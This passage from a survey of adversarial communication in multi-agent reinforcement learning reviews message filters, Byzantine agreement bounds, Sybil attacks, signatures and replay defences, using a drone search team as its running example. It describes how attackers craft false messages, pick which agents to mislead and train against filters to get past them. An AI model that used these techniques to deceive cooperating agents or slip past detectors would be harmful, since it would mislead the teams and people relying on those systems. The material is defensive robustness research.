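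The reconstructor has only the altered message. Xue and colleagues' attacker adds other content to the original message or mixes the two, so some of the original usually survives. But if an attacker replaces "kilometre 2" with "kilometre 9", the altered message contains nothing from which to recover the 2. Yu and colleagues make a similar objection, which is strong when alteration is unlimited.

The filter worked well within its own threat model. Xue and colleagues trained one malicious agent to reduce the team's reward while keeping its messages close to the originals. In the easier version of a traffic task, the attack reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In two versions of a hunting game, the attack cut the team's score by 40% and 33%, and the filter recovered most of the loss.

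A receiver can also check messages from several senders against one another. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) do this in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, using the fact that nearby agents should see related things. Each agent sends a compressed description of its observation, with an estimate of its uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how quantities vary together across space, learns how closely two descriptions should agree, given their senders' relative positions.

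The receiver then compares three explanations for each message:

- The sender is telling the truth, so its description should fit those of its neighbours.
- The sender is telling a plausible lie, describing a scene that could exist but is unrelated to its surroundings.
- The sender is telling an implausible lie, describing something that agents would hardly ever see.

The receiver calculates how well each combination of explanations fits the full set of messages. Its confidence in a sender is the total probability of the combinations in which that sender is truthful, and it uses this confidence to weight the sender's message. With six agents there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but only 13 if the designer assumes at most one liar.

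In the main experiment, six agents each saw a 9-by-9-pixel patch of a 32-by-32-pixel photograph and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. One agent could be hostile. A *faulty* attacker has no particular goal. A *naive* one tries to mislead the others without accounting for their filter. A *cautious* one keeps its messages within the normal range to get past whatever filter the others might use, and an *omniscient* one trains against the actual filter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

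| | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Reject unusually large messages | 72.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | – |
| Weight each message on its own plausibility | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Weight messages by how well they fit together | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

Comparing messages with each other was decisive against the cautious attacker, whose messages look normal individually but do not fit what the neighbours report.

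The method depends on an assumed maximum number of liars. In a test with eight agents and two cautious attackers, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two liars and 57.8% when it allowed for only one. Allowing for too many reduced accuracy only slightly. With one attacker, it fell from 76.8% when the filter allowed for one liar to 75.1% when it allowed for three. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a high number, at least in this task.

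### Reports that the receiver cannot check

An attacker that wants to mislead drone 7 can avoid contradicting what the drone has seen by reporting the walker somewhere drone 7 has not been. This is easy on a large moor, where each camera covers only a small patch. Each drone also broadcasts its position at every step, so anyone who listens can work out which ground drone 7 has searched.

Better training would not solve this problem for ADMAC's estimator. Suppose drone 4 reports a sighting at an unsearched spot. The report, drone 7's memory and drone 7's current observation may be the same whether the sighting is real or the attacker invented it. The training data then label the same input reliable in some cases and unreliable in others, so the estimator can do no better than output the proportion labelled reliable. That proportion depends on how many messages the researchers altered. Yu and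 colleagues give it as two thirds in the main text, but the settings in the appendix imply one half. In the tests the attacker altered at most 30% of messages, so the estimator may have underestimated how reliable they were.

Reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information, as in the example with the walker at kilometre 2 or 9. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their estimator was least accurate in Treasure Hunt, where only one agent knows where each treasure is.

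Drone 7 can check a larger area by comparing its neighbours' messages. If drone 5 has searched kilometre 9, its message may contradict drone 4's even though drone 7 has never been there. But a search team spreads out to avoid searching the same ground twice, and the less its members overlap, the fewer contradictions drone 7 can find. The Gaussian-process filter also treats each liar's description as independent of the others, so several hostile agents that describe the same false scene could appear to confirm one another.

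In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, Parada and Angeloudis have each self-driving car predict what another car's message should contain from that car's position and history. A network then turns the difference between the predicted and actual messages into a trust score. A surprising message gets a low score, but it may be surprising because it contains news rather than because it is false. The method therefore gives higher scores to messages that match the prediction, which are the ones the receiver needs least.

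The sender's behaviour may also provide evidence. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looks for faulty agents among traffic-signal controllers by combining their patterns of action with trust statistics from the communication system. On a network of 100 agents where 10% were faulty, the detector rated a randomly chosen faulty agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one 98.2% of the time. On 25 agents, with an attack that flipped observations, the figure was 84.3%. But an attacker can avoid leaving behavioural evidence. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, the malicious agents change only their messages and act exactly as they did before. When the attack is on the channel, the sender is honest, so its behaviour gives no evidence of the attack.

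### Attackers that train against the filter

Xue and colleagues also tested an attacker that can adapt, by freezing the trained filter in the hunting game and training the attacker again. The team's score fell by about 30% in one version and 20% in the other.

Their answer is to treat attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

1. Start with a small set of attackers and a small set of filters.
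2. Test every attacker against every filter and record the team's average reward.
3. Find a random mix for each side such that neither could do better by switching to anything else in its set. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game so far.
4. Train a new attacker against the mix of filters and a new filter against the mix of attackers. Add both to the sets and repeat until training finds no improvement.

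The resulting mix of filters had a higher expected reward than a single trained filter in all six settings with one attacker. The gains were modest, from about 2% to 11%. The largest gain was in the harder hunting game, where the reward rose from 31.9 to 35.4.

The filter helped much less than in the original study when Ma and colleagues tested it against a learned attack. In a *StarCraft* task, the attack reduced one team's win rate from 81.2% to 27.8%, and the filter raised it only to 33.2%. Across all eight combinations of task and communication method, the filter added between 0.3 and 9.7 percentage points. Without an attack, it slightly reduced performance in most cases because it sometimes altered genuine messages. Ma and colleagues' own method, which trains the team to rely less on a few important channels and does not judge messages, raised the win rate in the *StarCraft* task to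 60.4%.

Such training can severely weaken a filter, as Mitchell and colleagues' omniscient attacker shows. They measured damage as the increase in the agents' *loss*, the error that training is designed to minimise. Their filter removed 99.7% of the increase caused by the naive attacker and 97.5% for the cautious attacker, but only 15% for the omniscient one.

They argue that this is unavoidable. A filter that barely harms an honest team must let genuine messages through, and a capable attacker can make its messages similar enough to genuine ones to pass. They therefore propose judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that can still get through. Their filter did well by this measure. With the filter, the omniscient attacker increased the loss by 29%, whereas the naive attacker increased it by 578% without one.

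The same effect appeared in a task where a team of six agents had to cover a grid and one selfish member misled the others to claim more of the grid for itself. After 58 steps, an unprotected team had covered 64% as much as a fully cooperative one. With the filter, the team covered 92% as much when the selfish agent did not know about the filter, and 80% as much when that agent had trained against it.

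An attacker could exploit ADMAC in a similar way. In the example with three messages, the false message had strong preferences but a weight of only 0.05. Suppose the attacker finds a milder message, with preferences of −1, 2 and −1, that the estimator gives a weight of 0.9. The chance that drone 7 flies east then rises from 5% to 35%, which is much worse for the team but still far below the 92% that the original false message achieved at full weight.

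Yu and colleagues' experiments do not measure how well ADMAC resists such an attacker. The attacks are designed to make the victim's best action less likely, but Yu and colleagues do not say whether the attack calculations take the reliability weight into account. The test attacks are also similar to those used in training. FGSM uses the signs of the same gradient that the training attack follows, and choosing the worst of ten random messages resembles random replacement. The attacker also randomly chooses which messages to alter, whereas Standen and colleagues have since developed an attack that selects the messages with the most influence on the victim.

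### Reduced weight or outright rejection

Parada and Angeloudis's cars block a message if the trust score is below a threshold, rather than reducing its weight. The receiving car then builds a replacement from its own prediction and observation. This completely removes a detected lie, but if the message was genuine, the receiver loses any new information it contained.

The two approaches fail in different ways, as drone 4's false message shows. Suppose drone 7 rejects every message with a weight below 0.5 and fully accepts the rest. If drone 4's message has a weight of 0.49, drone 7 flies east with probability 3%. At 0.51, the probability is 92%, so an attacker that gets just above the threshold gains the full effect of its message. With ADMAC's gradual weights, the same change raises the probability only from 41% to 44%. Gradual weighting therefore gives an attacker less to gain from a small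 increase in weight, but it also lets a message rated more likely bad than good have a large influence.

Small weights can also add up. If four attackers each send drone 4's false message and each copy gets a weight of 0.15, drone 7 flies east with probability 57%. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed all four copies. But if the walker is to the east and two honest drones report it, each with a weight of 0.3, drone 7 again flies east with probability 57%. In this case, gradual weighting lets drone 7 act on two true reports that the threshold would have discarded. Letting doubtful messages add up is better if they are more likely to come from independent witnesses than from one attacker.

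Mitchell and colleagues' results give some evidence of how much rejecting messages reduces accuracy. They adjusted their simpler filters to give genuine messages an average weight of about 0.9, similar to their main filter. The filter that rejects unusually large messages therefore discards roughly one genuine message in ten. Without an attacker, its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 74.5% for the filter that gradually reduced the weight of individually implausible messages. The two filters also measure plausibility differently, so rejection may not explain the whole gap. The size limit gave no protection against the cautious attacker, because every hostile message stayed below it and received full weight.

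## What changes when the attacker can add fabricated messages?

In the examples so far, drone 7 received at most one message from each of its nine teammates, and the attacker could only change some of those messages. An attacker with its own transmitter can also add fabricated messages. A fabricated message does less damage to a vote than an altered message, because it doesn't replace a genuine one. But the attacker may be able to send far more fabricated messages, since it doesn't have to intercept anything.

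### Counting genuine and hostile messages

Suppose M genuine messages are due to one receiver in a step. The attacker alters C of them, deletes L others and adds A of its own. The receiver then gets M − C − L genuine messages and C + A hostile ones. The genuine messages are in the majority if M − C − L > C + A, or

M > 2C + L + A.

This is arithmetic, not a theorem from the literature. An alteration counts twice, once as a deletion and once as an addition, because it replaces a genuine message with a hostile one.

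For drone 7, M = 9:

| Altered (C) | Deleted (L) | Added (A) | 2C + L + A | Genuine messages received | Hostile messages received | Genuine majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | No (a tie) |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | No (a tie) |

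Drone 7 cannot work out these numbers from what it receives. It can count its messages, but the total is M − L + A, so it learns only the difference between additions and deletions. If the attacker deletes two messages and adds two, drone 7 still receives nine, as it would without an attack.

Defences that need more than a bare majority of genuine messages also cope better with added messages than with altered ones. If drone 7 ran the Ablated Message Ensemble on pairs of all the messages it received, most pairs would contain only genuine messages if the attacker added three messages (36 of 66 pairs), but not if it altered three (15 of 36).

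The effect of an added message can depend on how the receiver handles names. Suppose the attacker sends a second message as drone 4, so that drone 7 has two conflicting messages under one name. If drone 7 keeps both, it has one more hostile message. If it discards both, it has one fewer genuine message, so the attacker has achieved a deletion without jamming anything. In either case, the number of genuine messages minus the number of hostile ones falls by one. If drone 7 keeps whichever message arrives first, the attacker only has to transmit early in each step to replace the genuine message, and the difference falls by two.

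### Similar weights in research on agreement

Loss, Shi and Stern, in *Optimal Consensus in the Presence of Overlapping Faults and Total Omission*, study how n agents can agree on a value when there are three kinds of fault. The attacker controls up to t agents completely, can drop any message sent by s others, and can drop any message sent to r others. Their protocol works if

2t + r + s < n.

With ten agents, for instance, it can tolerate two hostile agents, three that may fail to send and two that may fail to receive, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

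Like the counting rule, this condition gives a lie twice the weight of a loss. But it counts agents across the whole team and the whole run, whereas the counting rule counts one receiver's messages in one step. It also has no term for messages added by outsiders, because the receiver in this model always knows who sent a message, so any false message must come from one of the t hostile agents. The model also lets agents sign their messages. According to Loss and colleagues, an earlier protocol that does not rely on signatures needs 3t + r + s < n, so each hostile agent counts three times.

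Agents that lose messages are honest, but they can still do harm by acting on incomplete information and passing it on. The protocols help these agents notice their own faults. If a message fails to arrive directly, the sender can relay it through all the other agents. An agent that hears from too few of the others concludes that it cannot receive reliably and drops out as a "zombie". A sender that learns that its messages are not getting through drops out as a "ghost".

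An agent that can lose messages in both directions is included in both r and s, so it counts as much toward the condition as a hostile one. The condition can be stricter than necessary. When no agent is hostile, a protocol by Loss and colleagues works even if all n agents lose messages, provided that each loses them in only one direction and at least one can send reliably.

These protocols are probably too slow for a drone that must choose a direction at every step. *OmniBA*, by Kamp, Loss and colleagues, presents a faster protocol under the same condition. Its expected number of messages grows with n², compared with n⁵ for an earlier protocol. It still takes about 18 rounds on average when fewer than half of the agents are faulty, and about 32 when up to three quarters are. It also assumes a somewhat weaker attacker, which cannot stop messages that an agent sent before being taken over.

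Schmid and colleagues cap the failures on each agent's incoming and outgoing links, and they also count a deletion as one and an alteration as two. If all the caps equal f, agreement among n agents requires n > 2f when links can only delete messages and n > 4f when links can fail in any way. Ten drones can therefore still agree if each loses up to four incoming and four outgoing messages per round, but if the failures are arbitrary, the limit is two incoming and two outgoing.

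In this model, an addition also counts as two. It puts a message on a link where the sender chose to stay silent, and that silence may have meant something, such as "I have seen nothing". Like an alteration, the addition erases this information and inserts a false report. Under the counting rule, by contrast, an added message joins the nine genuine ones and erases nothing.

### How many faults agreement can survive

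Santoro and Widmayer worked out separate limits for every combination of alterations, deletions and additions. Each processor starts with a 0 or a 1, and they all try to agree on one value. If they all start with the same value, they must choose it. The table applies the results to ten processors, each connected to all the others. The limits apply to the whole network, which carries up to 90 messages per step.

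| What the attacker can do | Faults per step with which all ten can still agree | Faults per step that can prevent even six from agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 8 | 9 |
| Alter | Any number | – |
| Add | Any number | – |
| Delete and alter | 8 | 9 |
| Delete and add | 8 | 9 |
| Alter and add | 8 | 9 |
| All three | 4 | 5 |

The middle column contains possibility results, which Santoro and Widmayer prove by giving a working protocol for each. The last column contains impossibility results, which apply to every deterministic protocol. Santoro and Widmayer consider agreement among six because five of ten processors can always agree without communicating, for instance if each keeps its starting value. One more fault per step therefore reduces the guarantee from agreement among all ten to nothing useful.

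With nine deletions, the attacker can block every message from one drone. It can keep the team undecided for ever by choosing a different drone at each step. If it always silenced the same drone, the other nine could still agree.

### Silence and timing as signals

The protocols all use the same idea. Suppose each of the ten drones starts with a 1 if it has seen the walker and a 0 if it has not. The drones all try to find out whether any of them has a 1.

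Suppose the attacker can change the content of every message but cannot block or fabricate messages. A drone that has seen the walker sends a message to everyone, and the other drones stay silent. Any message, whatever its content, means that someone has seen the walker, so the drones learn the right answer after one step.

When the attacker can only add messages, every drone sends its bit at every step. No link is ever silent, so the attacker cannot insert a message, and the receivers can trust the bits they receive.

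**Deletions only.** The drones repeat their messages: a drone that has seen the walker sends at every step, and so does every drone that hears from it. With eight deletions per step, the attacker cannot block all nine of the first drone's messages, so at least one other drone gets the news. The attacker then needs two deletions for each drone it keeps uninformed, so it can stop only four of the remaining eight from finding out, and six drones know. It can keep only one drone uninformed in the next step and none in the step after that. The paper's general formula gives an upper bound of 73 steps for a network of this kind, but four are enough here.

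Repetition combines well with either of the other methods, so deletions and alterations together have the same limit as deletions alone. The limit of eight for deletions and additions is realistic only if something prevents the attacker from jamming a message and transmitting another on the same link. An attacker that can do both can alter messages, so the limit for all three operations applies.

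Additions and alterations are harder to handle together because the method that handles one fails against the other. If silence means 0, a single added message looks like a sighting. If every drone sends at every step, the attacker can alter a 0 into a 1.

Santoro and Widmayer solve this by encoding a message's value in its timing. A drone sends a 0 only on even clock ticks and a 1 only on odd ones. An alteration can change a message's content but not its arrival time. The attacker can still add messages at the wrong time, so each drone sends its bit to every other drone by nine routes, one direct and one through each of the remaining eight drones. It repeats this for several cycles of two ticks each.

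Over nine cycles, the direct link delivers nine copies. Each of the eight indirect routes delivers eight, because its first copy arrives one cycle late. That makes 9 + 8 × 8 = 73 genuine copies. With eight faults per step, the attacker can add at most 72 copies of the wrong value, so the receiver can still identify the correct value.

When all three operations are possible, the time of arrival is no longer reliable evidence. The drones still use nine routes, but the receiver now takes the value it receives most often over nine steps. Four faults per step make 36 in total. If each turns a genuine copy into a false one, 37 genuine copies remain. The counting rule gives the same margins for M = 73, since 73 is one more than both 72 additions and twice 36 alterations.

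The impossibility proofs show why the limit falls from eight to four. Suppose drone 4 sends a message to everyone if it has seen the walker and stays silent if it has not. An attacker that cannot delete messages can make the two situations look alike only by adding a message on all nine links when drone 4 is silent. An attacker that can also delete messages can add them on five links when drone 4 is silent and delete them on the other four when it sends, so the other nine drones receive the same messages in both situations. This is the argument about kilometres 2 and 9, applied to the messages a drone sends instead of those it receives.

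### What constant broadcasting gives up

Alterations seem harmless in the table only because drones may stay silent. Santoro and Widmayer's *Distributed function evaluation in the presence of transmission faults* (1990) covers the case where every processor must transmit all the time. With ten processors, agreement among six is then impossible if the attacker can alter five messages per step, but still possible if it can alter only four. If processors may stay silent, they can agree even if the attacker alters all 90 messages.

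The drones on the moor broadcast at every step, so there are no silent links where an attacker could add fabricated messages. But since a message always arrives, its arrival carries no information, and the receiver depends entirely on content that the attacker can change.

A team that worried only about alterations could reserve part of each step for sightings and divide it into ten short slots, one for each kilometre of the moor. A drone that saw the walker at kilometre 2 would transmit only in the second slot, so an attacker that altered the transmission could not move the sighting to kilometre 9.

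However, this scheme would work poorly against an attacker who can transmit, because one burst of noise in the ninth slot would look like a sighting at kilometre 9. Radio attackers can usually transmit, so constant broadcasting seems safer for most teams. The scheme might suit a system where message content is unreliable but outsiders cannot transmit, such as one with a faulty encoder and a closed cable network.

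### One attacker with many names

All the limits above assume that the agents know who belongs to the team. If drone 7 knows that there are only ten drones, it can reject a message from an eleventh. Delivery drones from different companies, or cars that meet at a junction, have no list of members to check against. The attacker can then invent as many senders as it likes, so no fixed limit on A is credible.

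*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name. Douceur distinguishes an *entity*, such as a physical computer, from an *identity*, the name under which it appears to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Systems that compare several answers rely on those answers coming from different entities. If drone 7 accepts messages from any sender, one transmitter with ten invented names can outvote nine honest drones.

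Douceur argues that a large open system cannot prevent this in practice without a trusted authority that vouches for identities. His model is generous to the defenders, since every message reaches all honest entities and cryptography works. A receiver can ask each newcomer to prove that it has resources of its own, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computation. But there are several problems:

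- A powerful attacker can pass as several weak entities. If a laptop on the ground has twenty times the computing power of the simplest drone, it can solve the puzzles for twenty names.
- The tests have to be simultaneous. If drone 7 tests newcomers one after another, the same laptop can pass every time under a new name.
- Recommendations do not solve the problem. If three accepted members are enough to admit a new one, three hostile members can admit any number of invented ones.
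- Honest members also have to coordinate their tests. If they test at different times, even a weak attacker can present one name to one group and another name to the next, and get each group to recommend a different name.

A few additional identities per attacker can greatly reduce the share of attackers that a vote can tolerate. Douceur calculates that a system that can tolerate a fraction φ of hostile identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of hostile entities if each of them presents g identities. With φ = ½ and g = 5, this gives 10%. If every honest entity has only one identity, the limit is somewhat higher, because hostile identities make up half of the total when one entity in six is hostile.

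The owner of a ten-drone team can avoid the problem by loading a list of the team's members into every drone before the flight. In an open system, some authority has to maintain such a list. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that this authority must ensure each entity gets only one identity. In practice, this means checking by hand or in person, which may be costly or slow in a large system.

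### Recognising a transmitter by its signal

Robots can also look for physical evidence that two names belong to the same device. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) presents the Wi-Fi method behind the trust values in Yemini and colleagues' work. In its setting, "server" robots position themselves close to "client" robots to provide a service. A hostile client can invent many clients around itself and draw the servers away from the real ones.

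A client cannot easily predict or control the directional pattern of its signal, because the pattern depends on reflections from walls and other objects. Measuring the pattern normally takes a large antenna array, which a small robot cannot carry, so the server takes several measurements as it moves, for example by spinning on the spot, and combines them as if they came from an array. The server also uses the ratio between the signals at two of its antennas, so a client cannot disguise itself by changing its transmission power.

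The server then calculates a confidence value α between 0 and 1 as the product of two numbers. The first is close to 0 if the signal does not come from the position the client reports, and the second is close to 0 if another client's signal has the same pattern. When the servers decide where to go, they multiply each client's importance by its α.

Gil and colleagues tested this indoors with two flying servers and ten ground robots. The method detected 96% of the invented clients. Even when invented clients made up more than three quarters of the total, a ratio at which a vote would have failed, the servers ended up on average 3 cm from their best positions.

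The method assumes that each hostile client has one Wi-Fi antenna and that all servers are honest. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (2020) points out that the method's guarantees are probabilistic because wireless signals are noisy. That paper offers a firm guarantee when the attacker copies an existing agent, because all the copies share that agent's digital signature and the receiver can count them as one source. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) addresses attackers that work together. Its system, ScatterID, uses small tags that change how signals reflect, so that robots with a single antenna can tell transmitters apart.

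### From oral to signed messages

Cryptographers usually assume a much stronger attacker on the channel, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in the early 1980s. The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network, so it can read, delete, alter, delay and repeat any message, and send its own under any name. In the counting rule, only the number of messages would limit C, L and A. But the attacker cannot break the cryptography, so it cannot produce an agent's signature without that agent's secret key.

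Such an attacker can delete everything, so no defence can guarantee that a message arrives. A defence can only control which arriving messages the receiver believes.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how much signatures can help when the attacker is inside the team. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

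"The Byzantine Generals Problem" first considers "oral" messages, whose content the sender fully controls. Every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected. These assumptions exclude an attacker on the channel. Even so, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

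Three drones are enough to show the problem. Suppose drone 4 reports the walker's position to drones 7 and 8, which then compare what they heard. Drone 7 heard "kilometre 2", but drone 8 says drone 4 told it "kilometre 9". Drone 7 cannot tell whether drone 8 is lying or drone 4 told them different things. It has to accept drone 4's report if drone 4 is honest, so it must accept the report in both cases. By the same reasoning, an honest drone 8 that heard "kilometre 9" must accept that. If drone 4 is the liar, the two honest drones therefore accept different positions.

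If one of four drones lies, the three receivers can tell one another what they heard and take the majority. Ten drones can tolerate three liars the same way, but they have to pass on reports of reports of reports. The protocol by Lamport and colleagues needs 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages for a single original report.

If the drones sign their messages, drone 8 cannot invent a "kilometre 9" report from drone 4, because it cannot forge drone 4's signature. If drone 8 shows drone 7 a valid signature on that report, drone 7 knows that drone 4 signed two different positions. Lamport and colleagues showed that unforgeable messages make the problem solvable for any number of traitors.

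This is consistent with the limit of one half that Loss and colleagues give for agreement with signatures. The generals only have to settle on the same version of one commander's order, and if the commander is a traitor, any version will do. The limit of one half applies to a different problem, in which every agent has its own starting value, and if all honest agents start with the same value, they must choose it. For example, five signed reports of kilometre 2 and five of kilometre 9 do not show which five drones are honest.

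Signatures also help against attacks in transit, since they turn alterations into deletions and let the receiver reject additions from outsiders. If K teammates are compromised and C now counts only alterations in transit, the counting rule becomes

M > 2K + C + L.

Suppose three of drone 7's teammates are compromised and the attacker alters two other messages in transit. Without signatures, drone 7 receives five false messages and four genuine ones. If the messages are signed, it rejects the two altered ones, which leaves four genuine messages and three false ones. When all ten drones are honest, signatures mean the channel attacker can only delete messages, which raises Santoro and Widmayer's limit for the whole network from four faults per step to eight.

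Signatures do not prevent a Sybil attack in an open system. The attacker can create a key for each invented drone and sign its messages correctly. The signatures prove that all messages under one name come from a holder of the same key, but one attacker can hold a thousand keys. Drone 7 therefore also needs a way to check which keys belong to its teammates.

### Compromised senders, old messages and stolen keys

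If drone 4 is compromised, it signs its false reports with its own valid key, so it still counts as two in the counting rule. However, it cannot later deny sending those reports. If it sends different positions to different teammates, they can compare the signed messages and prove that it lied to at least one of them. If it sends the same false position to everyone, comparing the messages does not expose the lie.

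An attacker can also use a genuine message at the wrong time. Suppose drone 4 correctly reports that the walker is at kilometre 2, and the attacker records the message. Half an hour later, after the walker has moved on, the attacker transmits the recording. The signature is still valid because the message is unchanged. If the attacker also jams drone 4's current message, it has in effect altered that message, which again counts as two actions.

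To prevent such replays, drone 4 can include the number of the current step in what it signs. Drone 7 then accepts only messages for that step and only one from each sender, so both drones need clocks that agree. If drone 7 allows a tolerance of ten seconds, a recording stays usable for that long. Alternatively, drone 7 can store the highest number it has received from each sender and reject anything lower, but it must keep these numbers when it restarts. The signed part should also identify the mission, and the recipient if a message is meant for only one drone. Otherwise, the attacker could replay yesterday's reports or pass drone 8's instructions to drone 7.

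Delays cause a similar problem for protocols in which a message's meaning depends on when it arrives. In Santoro and Widmayer's protocol with even and odd ticks, a 0 that arrives one tick late is read as a 1. Their model excludes delays because the protocol assumes that attackers cannot delete messages, and a delay involves a deletion. A signature on the content alone would not detect the delay.

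Stolen keys are worse because an attacker that has drone 4's key can sign new messages with the right step number. If the real drone 4 is still transmitting, its teammates may receive two different messages for the same step, both correctly signed. They can then discard both and stop trusting the key, but they lose drone 4's reports. If the attacker can jam the real drone 4, the teammates receive only the fabricated messages and can't distinguish the attacker from a compromised sender.

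Kamp and colleagues limit the damage with *forward-secure* signatures. Each agent replaces its secret key in every iteration of the protocol and erases the old one, while its public key stays the same. An attacker that steals the current secret key cannot use it to sign messages for earlier iterations. Otherwise, the attacker could wait until an agent has made a proposal, take over that agent, and sign a contradictory proposal for the same iteration.

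Forward security does not protect messages sent after a key is stolen, because the thief can update the key just as its owner would. The team has to find out about the theft and tell every member to reject the key. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sets the same requirement for any authority that issues identities. An attacker that controls the channel can delete the warning before it reaches Drone 7.

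## What does the attacker know, and what should a defence be tested against?

An attacker that can alter two of drone 7's nine messages must choose which two and what to write in them. It can choose better if it knows how drone 7 reacts to messages. Two attackers with the same limit can therefore do very different amounts of damage, and a defence that withstands one may fail against the other.

The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box mostly describe access to the victim's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine how it turns inputs into actions. A white-box attacker can read them, while a black-box attacker has to learn by observation or trial and error how drone 7 reacts to messages. Ma and Li use "grey-box" for an attacker that controls one agent and can read only that agent's model. They consider this the more practical case, because anyone who has taken over an agent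 can easily read its model.

Researchers do not use the labels "black-box" and "white-box" consistently. Xue and colleagues' attacker learned by trial and error to reduce the team's reward, and Ma and Li call it black-box because it does not read any agent's model. Ma and colleagues call a similar attacker white-box because it knows the victim's reward. Wu, Ye and colleagues, in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, object that learning by trial and error on the real team would be easy to notice. Their black-box attacker has no access to the agents' weights or rewards and trains entirely on recordings. But those recordings contain every agent's observations, messages and actions, which is a lot of information for a black-box attacker.

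It is clearer to list what each attacker can read:

| Attacker | Victim's weights | Messages | Observations | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standen and colleagues (2026) | Yes | All | All | Not needed |
| Ma and Li | Only its own agent's | Those its agent receives | Only its own agent's | Not needed |
| Wu and colleagues | No | All | All | No, it estimates them from behaviour |

The table has no column for knowledge of the defence because none of these three studies tested a defended team.

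Grey-box access can be almost as good as white-box access. In Ma and Li's formulas, all agents use the same policy parameters, so an attacker that can read its own agent's weights also knows the victim's. The attacker lacks only the victim's observations and the other agents' latest messages. The same would be true of ten drones running identical software.

Ma and Li's attacker uses its own agent as a stand-in for the victim. It works out which changes to incoming messages would mislead its own agent, then makes similar changes to the message it sends. Ma and Li tested this with two agents looking for a stationary prey on a 3-by-3 grid. One agent was hostile and could change each message component by up to 0.3. The win rate fell from 100% to 72.8%, while an attack based on Xue and colleagues' method, with the same limit, only reduced it to 98.0%. A designer who had tested only the weaker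 attack would have thought the team almost immune. However, the only message the victim received was the hostile one, so the experiment gives little evidence about teams in which honest messages can offset false ones.

### Three ways to choose a false message

Random changes are the easiest attack to run and often a poor test. Wu and colleagues compared their learned attack with random changes on a channel that carries 16-bit messages, flipping the same number of bits in both cases. They ran the comparison in simulation and on small wheeled robots. The robots try to collide with a target, so more collisions are better for the team:

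| Task for the robots | Collisions, random flips | Collisions, learned flips |
|---|---|---|
| Chase a prey that only their teammates can see | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Chase a prey that each robot sees only when close | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Go to the target that a teammate names | 0.34 | 0.00 |

These are averages over only three runs. For the middle task, the paper's summary gives 0.05 under the learned attack, but its figures for the individual robots all round to zero. The 0.05 was apparently copied from the row above.

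In simulation, random flips had almost no effect on the middle task, however many bits the researchers flipped. Under the learned attack, however, the robots ignored the prey even when they could see it. The weak effect of random flips is therefore not good evidence that the robots could manage without messages by using what sight they have.

A gradient attack such as FGSM targets one decision at a time, so it may miss a false report that does its harm ten steps later. It also needs the victim's output to respond to small changes. If drone 7 takes a vote, a slight change to a message usually leaves every vote as it was, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to alter the message. A completely different message might still change the result. A defence can therefore resist gradient attacks only because they fail to find its weaknesses.

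An attacker trained by reinforcement learning does not have this problem, since it learns from whole missions. But training may produce an attack much weaker than the worst possible one. In a traffic task tested by Ma and colleagues, random messages reduced the win rate to 43.6%, while the learned attack reduced it only to 45.8%. If both attackers had the same limits, the learned one could have done at least as well by sending random messages. A tester should therefore run several kinds of attack and judge the defence by its worst result.

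### Finding the weakest link

In most earlier attacks on messages, the choice of message was random or fixed in advance. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues ask which agent an attacker should mislead, which of that agent's messages to alter, when, and for what purpose.

Their attacker misleads one agent at a time. The threat model limits how many of the victim's messages the attacker can alter, how far it can move them from the originals (an L2 distance of 1 in the experiments), and how often it can attack. The researchers tested attacks in about 25%, 50% and 75% of steps. They assume that fewer, smaller and less frequent changes are harder to detect, but their experiments did not include a detector.

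The attacker uses a gradient score to make its choices. For the message from agent j to agent i, the score is

P(i, j) = Σₙ |∂L/∂mᵢⱼ[n]|,

where mᵢⱼ[n] is the nth number in the message and L, the *loss function*, expresses what the attacker is trying to achieve. A high score means that a tiny change to the message would have a large effect on L. The attacker alters the messages with the highest scores, chooses the victim whose selected messages have the highest total, and strikes when that total passes a threshold.

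The paper compares three loss functions. The usual *untargeted loss* favours any departure from the victim's preferred action. The *maximum loss* pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst, and the *weighted loss* pushes it towards every alternative in proportion to how much worse the victim rates it.

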